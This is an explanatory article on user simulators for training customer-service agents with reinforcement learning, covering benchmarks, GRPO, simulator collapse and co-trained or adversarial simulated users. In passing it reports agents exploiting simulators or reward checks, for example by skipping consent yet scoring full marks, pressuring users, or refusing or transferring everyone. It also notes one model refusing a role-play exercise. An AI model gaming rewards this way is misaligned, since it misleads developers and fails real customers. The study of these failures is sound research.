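# Adversarial and co-evolving user simulators for agent reinforcement learning

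## Simulated users in agent training

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Today it is usually a large language model told to act as a particular person, such as a traveller who needs another flight. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define its job broadly as reproducing whatever a given user might do while pursuing a given task on a given system.

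Developers use simulators to train agents, which are models that help a user by talking and often by calling tools (software functions that look up or change records). Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, takes tens of thousands of conversations, and few companies could hire enough people for all of them. In the simplest setup, the simulator is frozen, meaning its weights and instructions stay fixed while the agent trains. The agent may then learn habits that work with this simulator but fail with other users. This concern has led researchers to train or adapt the simulator too.

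### One episode from start to finish

Much of this research borrows its format from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark. In one of its retail tasks, a language model plays a shopper named Mei Davis and receives a short private instruction. Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. She should ask for the return and the exchange together. If the shop will do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

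The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's policy document and a set of tools for reading and writing the order database.

A successful episode might begin with Mei making her request. The agent asks who she is, finds her account with one tool and opens her order with another. The policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent must tell her she cannot have both. It looks up cheaper beds and chairs, then reports that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She picks the return. The agent asks her to confirm and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. Mei has nothing more to ask, so the simulator sends a stop signal and the episode ends.

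A scoring program now compares the final database with the one the benchmark's annotators recorded as correct, and checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, so failing either check makes the reward for the whole episode 0. The wording and the number of turns do not affect the reward. This method works only if each instruction leads to a single correct database, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones. They concede that an agent that issues the return without asking for Mei's consent breaks the policy but still scores 1.

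### The simulator as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions in an environment that moves from state to state. Here, one part of the state is the content of the database, and the other is Mei's private instruction together with the conversation so far. The agent can read the database only through tools and cannot read the instruction at all, so the decision problem is partially observed. The agent must choose each action from the history of messages and tool results, and some actions, such as asking Mei which option she prefers, are useful only for the information they return.

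The database responds deterministically because the tools are ordinary code, but the language model samples Mei's words, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. She reads the agent's messages but never sees its tool calls.

The agent receives Mei's replies as observations, just as it receives tool results. The simulator is therefore part of the environment, and replacing it changes the problem. If the simulated Mei volunteers her preference at once, an agent can do well without asking, but if she changes her mind after hearing the two amounts, an agent that acts early will fail. In co-training, the agent and the simulator both update during the same training process, so the agent's environment changes while it is still learning to act in it.

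### Policy gradients, GRPO and the KL penalty

The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next message or tool call, which here is the language model itself. Policy-gradient training runs the agent through episodes, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make choices from better-than-usual episodes more probable and choices from worse ones less probable. Because the training uses episode scores, it doesn't require anyone to label the right message at each turn.

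The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, the user's replies and the tool results. Only the agent's choices depend on the agent's weights, so the other factors drop out of the policy gradient. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore masked user messages and tool results from the training loss. They trained models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the frozen simulator. Eight attempts per task over 25 passes through the data come to roughly 33,000 conversations. They also dropped the check on what the agent tells the user, because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools. As a result, their agent could have earned full reward for Mei's return without telling her the two amounts.

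"Better than usual" needs a yardstick. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without that model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

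Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the choices in that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts with Mei succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible question in a failed conversation is discouraged along with the mistakes. Training needs many groups to separate the useful moves from the useless ones. GRPO also clips each update, which limits how far one batch of episodes can shift the agent's probabilities.

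If all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. About 99% of groups contain both outcomes when the agent satisfies the user half the time, but only about a third do when it satisfies the user 5% of the time. Making simulated users harder therefore eventually increases the share of groups from which the agent learns nothing.

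The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ the reference and β the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes text that the trained model writes and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that text. It is zero when the models agree and grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the reference finds unlikely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the charge: when the reward comes from a learned model, a policy that maximizes it freely may exploit that model's errors.

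*DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.001. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit the penalty. A user simulator that is being trained can have its own KL penalty, which keeps its wording close to ordinary language, but the simulator may still lose track of the user's goal.

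### τ-bench, τ²-bench and how to read their scores

The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept both domains and added a telecom domain in which the user has tools too. For example, the agent has to talk a customer through switching off airplane mode because it cannot do so itself. Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralized version of the partially observed problem, in which two players have their own actions and observations but share a single reward for the outcome. An adversarial user simulator does not fit this model, since it earns reward when the agent fails. The simulated phone also limits what the user can plausibly report, and the telecom simulator had an error rate of 16%, against 40% for the retail one, even though both were cooperative and frozen.

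Current models do well on the older domains. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.3% on airline, 81.3% on retail and 85.1% on telecom. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 35% on airline and 61% on retail, on an earlier version of the tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) added a much harder banking domain, with rules scattered over 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts published results for frontier models on that domain at around 25%.

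Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks are invalid because they are unsolvable or have no single right answer. The scoring code is also flawed because it discards trials in which the agent keeps producing empty or malformed output. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks when those trials were discarded and 28.7% when they were counted as failures. Strong models' scores barely changed. A high τ-bench score for a small trained agent is therefore weak evidence of ability unless one knows how its developers counted these trials.

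Two measures summarize repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues proposed for customer service, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. A benchmark score averages these over tasks.

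An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 trials has a pass@4 of 1, because every set of four trials includes at least one success. Its pass^4 is 0.2, because only one of the five possible sets leaves out the failure. For a shop that serves thousands of customers, pass^4 is the more relevant measure.

GPT-4o's 61% on retail fell to about 25% at pass^8. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. The instruction and the database stay the same across these trials, and only the sampling of words differs. Pass^k against one frozen simulator therefore measures consistency with that simulator, not how the agent would perform with a different kind of customer.

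### Harder, more varied, more realistic

Researchers change user simulators for three reasons, which papers often conflate. They may want harder users, so that the agent fails more often and has something left to learn; more varied users, so that it meets many ways of asking for the same thing; or users who behave more like real people.

The example of Mei shows how these aims can conflict. If training makes her refuse to identify herself or her order, she becomes very difficult but useless for training, because no agent could find the order to return. Regret, the gap between what a strong agent could score with a given user and what the trained agent scores, distinguishes this kind of difficulty from the useful kind. Her refusal is also unrealistic, since a real shopper who wanted her money back would give her name. But if the designers instead fit Mei to records of actual customers, and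 most of those customers state their name and order number straight away, making her more realistic also makes her easier.

Variety conflicts with both realism and difficulty. A simulated shopper who answers only in riddles adds variety but doesn't behave like a real customer. Balog and Zhai list validity (agreement with how real users behave) and variation as separate requirements, and warn that too much variation produces arbitrary behaviour. Rewarding difficulty can also reduce variety. If shoppers who reverse their choice at the last moment reliably cause the agent to fail, training pushes a simulator rewarded only for those failures to make every shopper do it.

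The mix of simulated users has to be realistic, as well as each individual user. A shopper who changes her mind is believable, but if half of simulated shoppers do so and only one in fifty real shoppers does, the agent may learn to ask for confirmation repeatedly and annoy the other forty-nine. τ-bench allows a direct check because people can take the simulator's place while the agent and the reward stay the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this approach.

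### Difficult customers and attackers

Some simulators model difficult customers, who have a legitimate goal but make it hard for the agent to reach. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces simulated users who ask for services the agent cannot provide, go off topic, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. A separate module tracks which facts the user has given the agent, and the simulator must deliver all of them before the conversation can end. Going off topic reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users across five agent models on τ-bench and an older set of booking dialogues. The agents had received all the information they needed, so the loss reflects how they handled the conversation, although the weakest model often failed because it ran out of the 30 steps allowed.

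An attacker wants something that the policy forbids. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs attackers with honest customers in the same scenario. In one pair, the attacker tries to have a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the shop's required approval, while the honest customer asks for the refund on a gift card already attached to the account. It also varies the tone from polite to commanding while keeping the goals and rules fixed, so either kind of user can be courteous or rude.

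Security researchers use "adversarial" to describe a customer's intent, but a user simulator is called adversarial because of its reward, and the customers it plays may be honest. The distinction matters because what counts as a failure depends on the customer's intent. The agent fails if Mei does not get her return or if the gift-card attacker gets his card. An agent trained only on attackers can score well by refusing everyone.

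*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a customer who complains about a restaurant order, refuses to send a photo and insists on a full refund. His complaint may be genuine, but the rules forbid immediate compensation without the photo. The trained agent kept to that rule and passed the refund request on for standard review. It earned full marks for following procedure but 2 out of 5 for customer satisfaction. A reward based only on satisfaction would have pushed it to grant the refund.

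## Deciding whether the simulated user should change

After settling the agent's reward, a developer has to choose the simulated users the agent will train with. The developer can keep a single simulator frozen throughout training, write several kinds of user by hand and mix them, or let the simulator adapt as the agent improves. Adaptation takes the most resources and can fail in new ways, so whether to use it depends on which problems the other two options leave unsolved.

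### How an agent overfits to one frozen simulator

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents trained against a single language model systematically fail to generalize. It attributes this to mode collapse, the tendency of a language model to give the same few answers where many would be reasonable. For example, a model asked many times for a joke about coffee will mostly tell the same one. Mode collapse seems to arise partly because people who rate text prefer what sounds familiar, and training on their ratings amplifies that preference.

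A mode-collapsed model that plays the simulated user Mei Davis answers a given question in much the same way every time. The agent then learns a narrow strategy that exploits the usual answer and works poorly with users who answer differently. Yu and colleagues call this "simulator collapse".

Suppose, for example, that half of real shoppers accept the first option an agent offers and the other half want to hear the alternatives, but the simulator accepts the first offer 95% of the time. An agent could take a shortcut by offering only the return and processing it at once, which succeeds with every shopper who accepts and fails with the rest. Or it could set out both options first, which succeeds with 80% of shoppers, real or simulated, because a longer conversation leaves more room for mistakes. The shortcut succeeds 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time with real shoppers.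 Reinforcement learning therefore favours the shortcut, and the developer cannot see the problem in the training curve. With eight attempts per task, about two-thirds of the groups of eight would include no shopper who wants alternatives.

In simulator collapse, the simulator is never trained and its behavior is narrow from the start. A simulator in training can instead collapse toward unrealistic difficulty, where it stops responding to the agent and makes the agent fail whatever the agent does. Training the simulator may therefore fix simulator collapse but make the simulator unrealistically difficult.

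Agents can also exploit a simulator more crudely. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a blog post on the website of Nicholas Tomlin, one of the paper's authors, warns that an agent may find wording that makes the simulator cooperate when a person would not. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) similarly argues that if simulated customers resist too little after a hard sell, training rewards pressure that real customers ignore or punish.

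Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Verbalized Sampling, leaves the simulator's weights unchanged. The prompt asks the model for several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program draws one, so Mei's less likely answers turn up more often. The second is a form of co-training that pairs the agent with a population of simulators, which keeps it from learning behavior that works with only one of them.

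Both remedies, Verbalized Sampling and co-training, were tested on Persuasion for Good, in which the agent asks people to give to charity, on τ²-bench, and on CooperBench, which tests cooperation. Compared with training against one simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9% and co-training by up to 14%. A study with human users found similar gains. With both remedies, the agent also kept a variety of strategies that it loses when trained against a single simulator.

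These gains are best cases, not averages, and they don't show that the simulator has to learn. The 9% gain came from a simulator whose weights never changed, so variety alone brought a good part of the benefit. Unlike the baseline, co-training uses several simulators and trains them, so the 14% gain could come from either change or both. Several different frozen models might achieve much of it. The human study is more valuable evidence than the gains with unseen simulators, which could still reflect quirks that language models share.

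### When the frozen simulator is simply bad

Sometimes an agent learns badly because its simulator makes mistakes. In *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, where users have their own tools. Open-weight models were unreliable at simulating these users. In one example, the simulated user ignored the agent's instruction and called a series of irrelevant tools until the task failed. The agent received a reward of zero even though it had behaved correctly.

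Gao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the user model on synthetic conversations before training the agent. The agent and simulator started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the agent's success rate before reinforcement learning was 85.4%. It fell to 75.6% when the agent trained with the original user model, but rose to 95.6% when it trained with the fine-tuned one instead. GPT-4.1 played the user in the tests, so the improvement doesn't come only from the agent's familiarity with the training simulator. But the comparison covers a single domain, in which a simulated user can make more mistakes than usual.

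The agent's ten-point fall is a little surprising. If the simulated user ruins 40% of conversations whatever the agent does, a good move that would otherwise succeed 90% of the time succeeds 54% of the time, and a poor move drops from 50% to 30%. The good move still scores higher, so the agent should still improve, but more slowly. The fall suggests either that random failures hid the difference between good and poor moves or that the agent learned to work around this particular user's mistakes. Larger batches of conversations would help with the random failures, but they would only reinforce habits that suit a faulty user.

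A bigger model does not reliably make a better simulator either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares two simulators from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, as training partners for a small agent on 34 retail tasks. After four passes through the data, each agent outperformed the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 points with the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger simulator led by 3 points with the smaller one and tied with the larger. Each test had three rounds of 34 conversations, so a lead of 3.9 points is four conversations out of 102, and each agent was trained only once. The results give no stable ranking of the two simulators, but the four-pass results may be a sign of overfitting to the training simulator after a short run.

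A frontier model may refuse to play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 did so in a persuasion exercise, and the resulting scores of zero had nothing to do with the agent's ability.

A subtler problem with fitting the simulator to recorded conversations is that the people in them were talking to other agents. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) uses nine footwear-shopping agents to train simulators and four others to test them, and compares simulators with and without information about the agent they face. Without that information, a measure of mismatch based on how much the user writes rose from 1.76 in two-turn conversations to 7.19 in conversations of six or more turns, compared with a rise from 1.28 to 2.14 when the simulator had it. Because an agent in reinforcement learning keeps changing, a frozen simulator may become less accurate during training, even if it was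 accurate at the start.

### Users written by hand

The easiest way to add variety is to write difficult behaviour into the simulator. Shim and colleagues did this for their four kinds of non-collaborative user with prompts and a few helper models, without training any model on the user's side.

To create requests the agent cannot meet, a model reads the user's goal and adds three wishes that the available tools don't support, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. To make a user wander off topic, the program picks a random persona, generates a remark to suit it and merges it into the user's message. If the agent ignores the remark, the user complains. The user becomes impatient when the agent announces a failure or still hasn't finished after receiving everything it needs. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user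 stays cynical. To produce incomplete messages, a model rewrites the user's words in the style of very short real messages, or the program cuts them off partway.

The module that tracks what the user has told the agent also accounts for messages that are cut short. If Mei's message breaks off before her order number, the module marks the number as unsent, so she still has to supply it. The program separately checks each finished conversation and reruns it if the user didn't convey the whole goal. Shim and colleagues can therefore make a user awkward without making the task unsolvable.

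They also found that small models trained only with cooperative users improved much less with difficult users than with cooperative ones. This is a reason to include difficult users in training, though it doesn't show how much including them would help. The method is limited because its designers must think of every behaviour and decide how often it occurs, so an agent that has mastered all four will meet no new ones. The designers also removed eight τ-bench tasks whose correct solution is to transfer the customer to a person, because agents under pressure transferred customers far too often. Anyone who trains on such users has to set the reward for transfers carefully, or the agent will learn to transfer every difficult customer.

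After the inconclusive test of simulator size, *Not Every User Says It All* kept the simulator fixed and directly controlled how much of the user's information reaches the agent. This changes one property that a developer can name and measure, whereas replacing the simulator changes tone, obedience, memory and much else at once.

Developers can also vary the task while keeping the user's manner the same. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 generated tasks in which the database enforces company rules by rejecting forbidden changes. Many tasks start one step from breaking a rule. For example, if a booking system has N places, the designers fill N − 1 of them. The simulated users include newcomers with little information and people whose circumstances conflict with what they want. In the hardest tasks, some users are stubborn or hold false beliefs. A 32-billion-parameter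 agent trained on this material reached 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7%. The training combined imitation of successful conversations with reinforcement learning, so the gain is weak evidence for the value of the varied users on their own.

Some developers may want to adapt the simulator only because too many groups of attempts end in all successes or all failures. Two easier fixes are to drop those groups and to make more attempts per task. Gao and colleagues drop them from each batch. When they kept them on airline tasks, success fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, and the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded fell from 52% to 40%. They also ran up to 64 attempts per task. Even if an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a group of 64 will contain at least one failure about 96% of the time.

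Zeng and colleagues instead give credit for partial progress. They count the database rows that still differ from the target and compare the count with the difference at the start:

progress = 1 − (remaining difference / initial difference)

The reward for each step is the change in progress, and trying to break a rule incurs a penalty. An agent that makes three of four equal corrections reaches 0.75, whereas a success-or-failure check would give it 0. The agent can therefore still learn from a group of attempts in which none completes the task, and there is less need to make users easier. However, the measure can't credit a good question, because asking one doesn't change the database.

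### What can adapt

If hand-written users run out of lessons, a training system can change four parts of the simulator.

A simulator can adapt by changing how often it draws each user profile. Once the agent handles shoppers who change their minds, the simulator draws fewer of them and more of the users the agent still handles poorly. This is the safest form of adaptation because the designers wrote and checked every profile. However, it can't produce a customer outside their list, and it may push the mix of customers far from the mix in real use.

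Rewriting a few words of the prompt can make Mei less forthcoming, more talkative or more doubtful, and the change takes effect immediately. But her instruction also determines the correct final database. If the rewrite lets her accept a different refund, the scoring program will mark an agent wrong for doing as she asked. Changing sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, leaves the instruction intact.

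It can edit explicit rules about what the user reveals and when. Rules are easy to inspect and reverse, and they produce the same reply every time, but they cover only the situations their author foresaw.

Finally, the developer can train the simulator's weights. Only this option can discover behaviour nobody described in advance. It also requires a reward for the simulator, and whatever that reward omits, such as honesty about the user's goal, can disappear during training. A harmful change in the weights is harder to find than a bad sentence in a prompt, because the developer can only infer it from conversations.

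### A coding agent that edits the user

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts prompts and rules but leaves the simulator's weights unchanged. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, supervises the training of a smaller agent. At regular intervals, the coding agent reads conversations, rewards and training statistics. It can then change the simulated user, the reward, the episode length or the training settings while the run continues, and it keeps notes for later runs.

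The simulated user has two versions. One is a language model, by default an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for role-play. The other is a set of rules that turn each parsed message from the trained agent into a fixed reply. A mixing coefficient ε sets the chance that an episode uses the rules:

user = rules with probability ε, language model with probability 1 − ε

Most of the detailed evidence comes from ColBench, a benchmark in which the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description. The simulated user can see a reference solution that is hidden from the agent, and answers questions about it. The editable rules include how many facts each reply may contain and how often the user volunteers one.

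A success gate keeps the coding agent from making training harder while the learner is still struggling. The system rejects any proposed change that raises difficulty until the relevant recent success rate reaches 0.80. On ColBench, it rejected four early attempts to change the maximum number of steps. The gate doesn't check whether the new difficulty is fair, so once the learner is doing well, it could allow a simulated user that withholds an essential fact.

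EAU's gains were large on ColBench and much smaller on τ²-bench. With Qwen3-4B as the trained agent, EAU scored 0.600 on the stricter of ColBench's two success measures, against 0.439 for InfoPO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and 0.200 for plain PPO. On τ²-bench, EAU averaged 21.5%, against 18.5% for PPO, but its score on retail tasks was 18.1%, well below InfoPO's 24.4%.

Cai and colleagues' ablations, which removed or replaced parts of the system, give little support for crediting the simulated user with its gains. On ColBench's more lenient measure, plain PPO scored 0.284 with the language-model user, 0.229 with the rule-based user and 0.294 with an even mixture. The mixture's 0.01 advantage over the language-model user is smaller than the standard deviations across repeated evaluations, 0.046 for the language model and 0.019 for the mixture. The full system scored 0.685,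 so nearly all of its gain came from something other than mixing the two users.

A generic coding agent, told only to improve the training, reached 0.317. It lacked both the rule-based user and the detailed instructions for intervening during a run, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. On UserGym, the third benchmark, the documented controls could edit the user in only one of five training environments. In the other four, they could edit the rewards and the episode length. Gains on UserGym are therefore stronger evidence for automated maintenance of a training run than for co-evolving users.

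The mixture didn't evolve either, since ε stayed at 0.5 throughout the two ColBench runs that Cai and colleagues analysed. They say these runs provide no evidence for adapting it. Success rates with the two versions of the user differed by 0.29, which makes a combined rate hard to interpret. A combined rate of 0.80 could mean about 0.95 with one version and 0.65 with the other. If the success gate used the combined rate, it could open while the agent was still failing about a third of the time with one version.

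EAU and the baselines weren't compared at equal compute. EAU could use up to five runs for each experiment, and on ColBench the coding agent restarted the first three after finding severe faults. The comparison leaves out those runs and the cost of Claude Opus 5, and most of the baseline scores come from an earlier paper. The standard deviations measure variation across repeated tests of one trained agent, not across repetitions of the whole process. Cai and colleagues kept test results away from the coding agent and reported the last checkpoint of the last run, which rules out choosing a checkpoint because it happened to score well.

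The errors they recorded are more instructive than the scores. One control required the agent to ask a minimum number of questions, but its counter skipped any turn in which the agent both asked a question and gave an answer, and 41% of episodes deadlocked. The coding agent found the fault by reading conversations, and the code could be repaired. A developer who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the simulated users were too hard.

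Another change raised the number of facts per reply from one to three. The simulated user then disclosed the reference solution in replies of 837 characters, so the coding agent reversed the change. The coding agent also tried letting the user volunteer facts more often. One measure of success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent being trained asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The exercise was meant to teach that agent to ask questions, so the coding agent reversed this change too.

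Some controls didn't work as their names implied. A cap on the number of disclosures didn't count repeated ones, and a leak filter blocked one category of fact while the leak was in another. The coding agent tried one setting at 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 and then 0.9 again, and none of the changes moved the result by more than the noise level of 0.228. With that much noise, a single run can reveal a broken counter but can't show whether a slightly more reticent simulated user trains the agent better.

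### Conditions that favour each choice

A frozen simulator is the right starting point when the simulated user in failed conversations loses track of the goal, misuses tools or ignores clear instructions. Gao and colleagues' result suggests repairing those faults first, since an adaptive system would otherwise build on them. Freezing also makes the training curve easier to interpret, because a rising success rate then means the agent has got better at dealing with that simulator. If the simulator is adapting too, a flat curve may mean that the agent has stalled or that it is improving as the users get harder, and only a separate fixed test can distinguish the two.

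Several frozen models, or one frozen model with Verbalized Sampling, can supply a variety of simulated users without any risk that the users drift during training. This is worth trying when the agent does well with its training simulator but noticeably worse with others, the pattern Yu and colleagues describe.

Hand-written simulated users suit a developer who already knows what goes wrong. A company whose support records are full of half-finished messages can quickly write a user who behaves that way, and track the missing information as Shim and colleagues do. The approach works less well when nobody knows which customers the agent will fail.

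Adapting the simulated user is worthwhile when the agent succeeds almost every time with its current simulated users, still fails with people or unseen simulators, and has a reward that code can check. Changing how often each profile appears is the natural first step, because it leaves the users as their designers wrote them. Editing prompts and rules requires a person or a capable coding agent to read the resulting conversations. Training the simulator's weights makes sense when nobody has managed to describe the failures that matter and the developer can test whether a competent agent could still have helped the users that training produces.

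## Joint training before large language models

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups trained simulated users alongside agents, using small neural networks for both, mostly on restaurant and travel bookings. The training was cooperative, with both sides earning reward when the agent met the user's goal. The scores are now outdated, but some of these papers tested their agents with more than one partner, which shows how much of a gain came from the agent itself.

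### The limits of hand-written rules

Most simulators of the period followed an agenda. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian et al., 2019) describes one for restaurant search. The simulator receives a goal, such as a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of town with a table for five on Monday. Hand-set rules and probabilities then determine the user's next dialogue act, a label such as "make reservation" for what the message does. A template or a small language model supplies the wording.

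The rules keep the simulated user on its goal and don't require a large set of annotated conversations. But even restaurant search had many corner cases, and Shi and colleagues considered rules impractical for a task like negotiation. Hand-written rules also let the agent practice only with moves that their writers had foreseen.

Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, observed that a reliable simulator is often as hard to build as a good agent. They therefore trained both on recorded conversations, then let them improve by talking to each other.

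### Alternating updates with a shared reward

Liu and Lane used DSTC2, a collection of conversations between people and an automated guide to restaurants in Cambridge. Their simulated user was a recurrent neural network, which reads a conversation turn by turn and keeps a memory of it. Given a goal, it chose one of 100 actions and filled in values such as "Italian". A template then turned the result into a sentence. The agent chose from 52 actions, searched a restaurant database and kept an estimate of what the user wanted.

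After each turn, a scoring function compared that estimate with the user's true goal. Both sides received the change in the score:

rₖ = scoreₖ − scoreₖ₋₁

This rewards progress, much like the reward Zeng and colleagues later computed from database rows. The user receives the same reward, so training also pushes the user to state its wishes in a way the agent understands.

Liu and Lane froze either the agent or the user for 100 conversations while the other learned, then swapped them, so that each learned with a partner that wasn't changing. They repeated this until the results settled. After supervised training, which only imitates recorded conversations, the agent and user succeeded together 35.3% of the time. Training the agent alone against the frozen user raised this to about 50%. Training both raised it to 61.1% with a basic policy-gradient method and 64.7% with one that also learns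 to predict the reward.

The jointly trained agent was ahead by 11 to 14 points, but the two agents were tested with different simulated users. The agent may have improved, the user may have become easier to understand, or the two may have learned habits that worked only with each other. Liu and Lane kept some randomness in the user's choices during testing to make such habits less useful. They didn't test either agent with an independent simulator or with people.

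### Two learners that exchange only text

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (Papangelis, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the same restaurant data but trained both sides at the same time. A "seeker" looked for a restaurant and a "provider" had the database. Each had its own networks for understanding and writing sentences, and neither had access to the other's internal labels, which made the task much harder. In one conversation, the provider correctly selected the action of giving the phone number, but its sentence generator gave the postcode.

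Each side chose from 23 actions with an algorithm called WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast" policy hill climbing. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s, and a running average π̃ of its past policies. The current policy π counts as winning if

Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a) > Σₐ π̃(s, a) Q(s, a)

In WoLF-PHC, a learner takes small steps when it is winning and larger steps when it is losing, so it adjusts quickly when its partner's behaviour has changed. Papangelis and colleagues also tried deep policy-gradient methods, including with alternating updates, but these did worse than WoLF-PHC and the supervised agents.

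The seeker and the provider both gained reward for a successful conversation and lost a little for every turn. The seeker also lost reward for each request in its goal that it failed to make, and the provider for each request it failed to answer. After 20,000 training conversations, the pair succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a supervised pair, averaged over three training runs.

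In another experiment, Papangelis and colleagues rewarded each side only for success as judged from its own side. The provider succeeded if its offer met every wish it had heard, even if the seeker had left one out. Overall results got worse because the two stopped helping each other. The provider asked few questions, and the seeker didn't repeat its wishes after a wrong offer.

In the one test with an independent, rule-based seeker, a provider trained jointly by exchanging dialogue acts succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 81% for a supervised provider. This is good evidence that joint training can also improve an agent's performance with other partners, but the test used only dialogue acts, not sentences. When the jointly trained pair had to communicate in text, its success rate was only 52.6%. Papangelis and colleagues left testing with people to future work.

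### Dividing the reward by role

A shared reward has a credit problem. If the user forgets to mention a price limit and the agent books an expensive restaurant, both sides are penalized for the user's mistake. Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into an agent part, a user part and a shared part. Each side maximizes its own part plus the shared one:

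agent's return = Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ agent + rₜ shared)

user's return = Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ user + rₜ shared)

The discount γ was 0.99, so later rewards counted slightly less. The parts had these values:

| When | Agent's part | User's part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn | −5 for an empty turn; −1 for not answering a request at once | −5 for an empty turn; −1 for requesting information before stating every constraint | −1 |
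| A sub-goal is complete | none | none | +5 |
| End of conversation | +20 if the agent met the goal as the user described it, otherwise −5 | +20 if the user stated every constraint and request, otherwise −5 | +20 if the agent met the true goal, otherwise −5 |

Suppose a user wants an expensive European restaurant and its phone number. She first asks for a European restaurant and its number but doesn't mention the price, so she scores −1. The agent names a cheap restaurant and leaves out the number, so it also scores −1. She asks for the number again, still without mentioning the price, and scores another −1. The agent gives her the number and she ends the conversation.

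The two turns reduce the shared reward by 2. At the end, the user's part falls by 5 because she never stated the price, the agent's part rises by 20 because it found what she described, and the shared part falls by 5 because the restaurant isn't expensive. Ignoring the small discount, the agent's part is 19, the user's is −7 and the shared part is −7, so the agent's return is 12 and the user's is −14. Under the shared part alone, both would have received −7.

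The agent earns a return higher than 12 if it asks about the price in its first reply. Each side still loses a point on that turn, because the user requested the number too early and the agent didn't give it at once. The user then says "expensive", and the agent names a suitable restaurant and gives its number. Over the two turns, the shared part is −2 + 5 + 20 = 23, each side's own part is −1 + 20 = 19, and both returns are 42. The shared part thus preserves the incentive to help, which Papangelis and colleagues lost when they removed the shared part.

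Takanobu and colleagues first trained the agent and the simulated user to imitate human conversations, then had both learn simultaneously. They divided the reward into a part for the agent, a part for the user and a shared part, and trained a value network to predict each one. A choice's advantage is how much better the result was than the network predicted. The agent's update adds the advantages for its own part and the shared part, and the user's update adds those for the user's part and the shared part.

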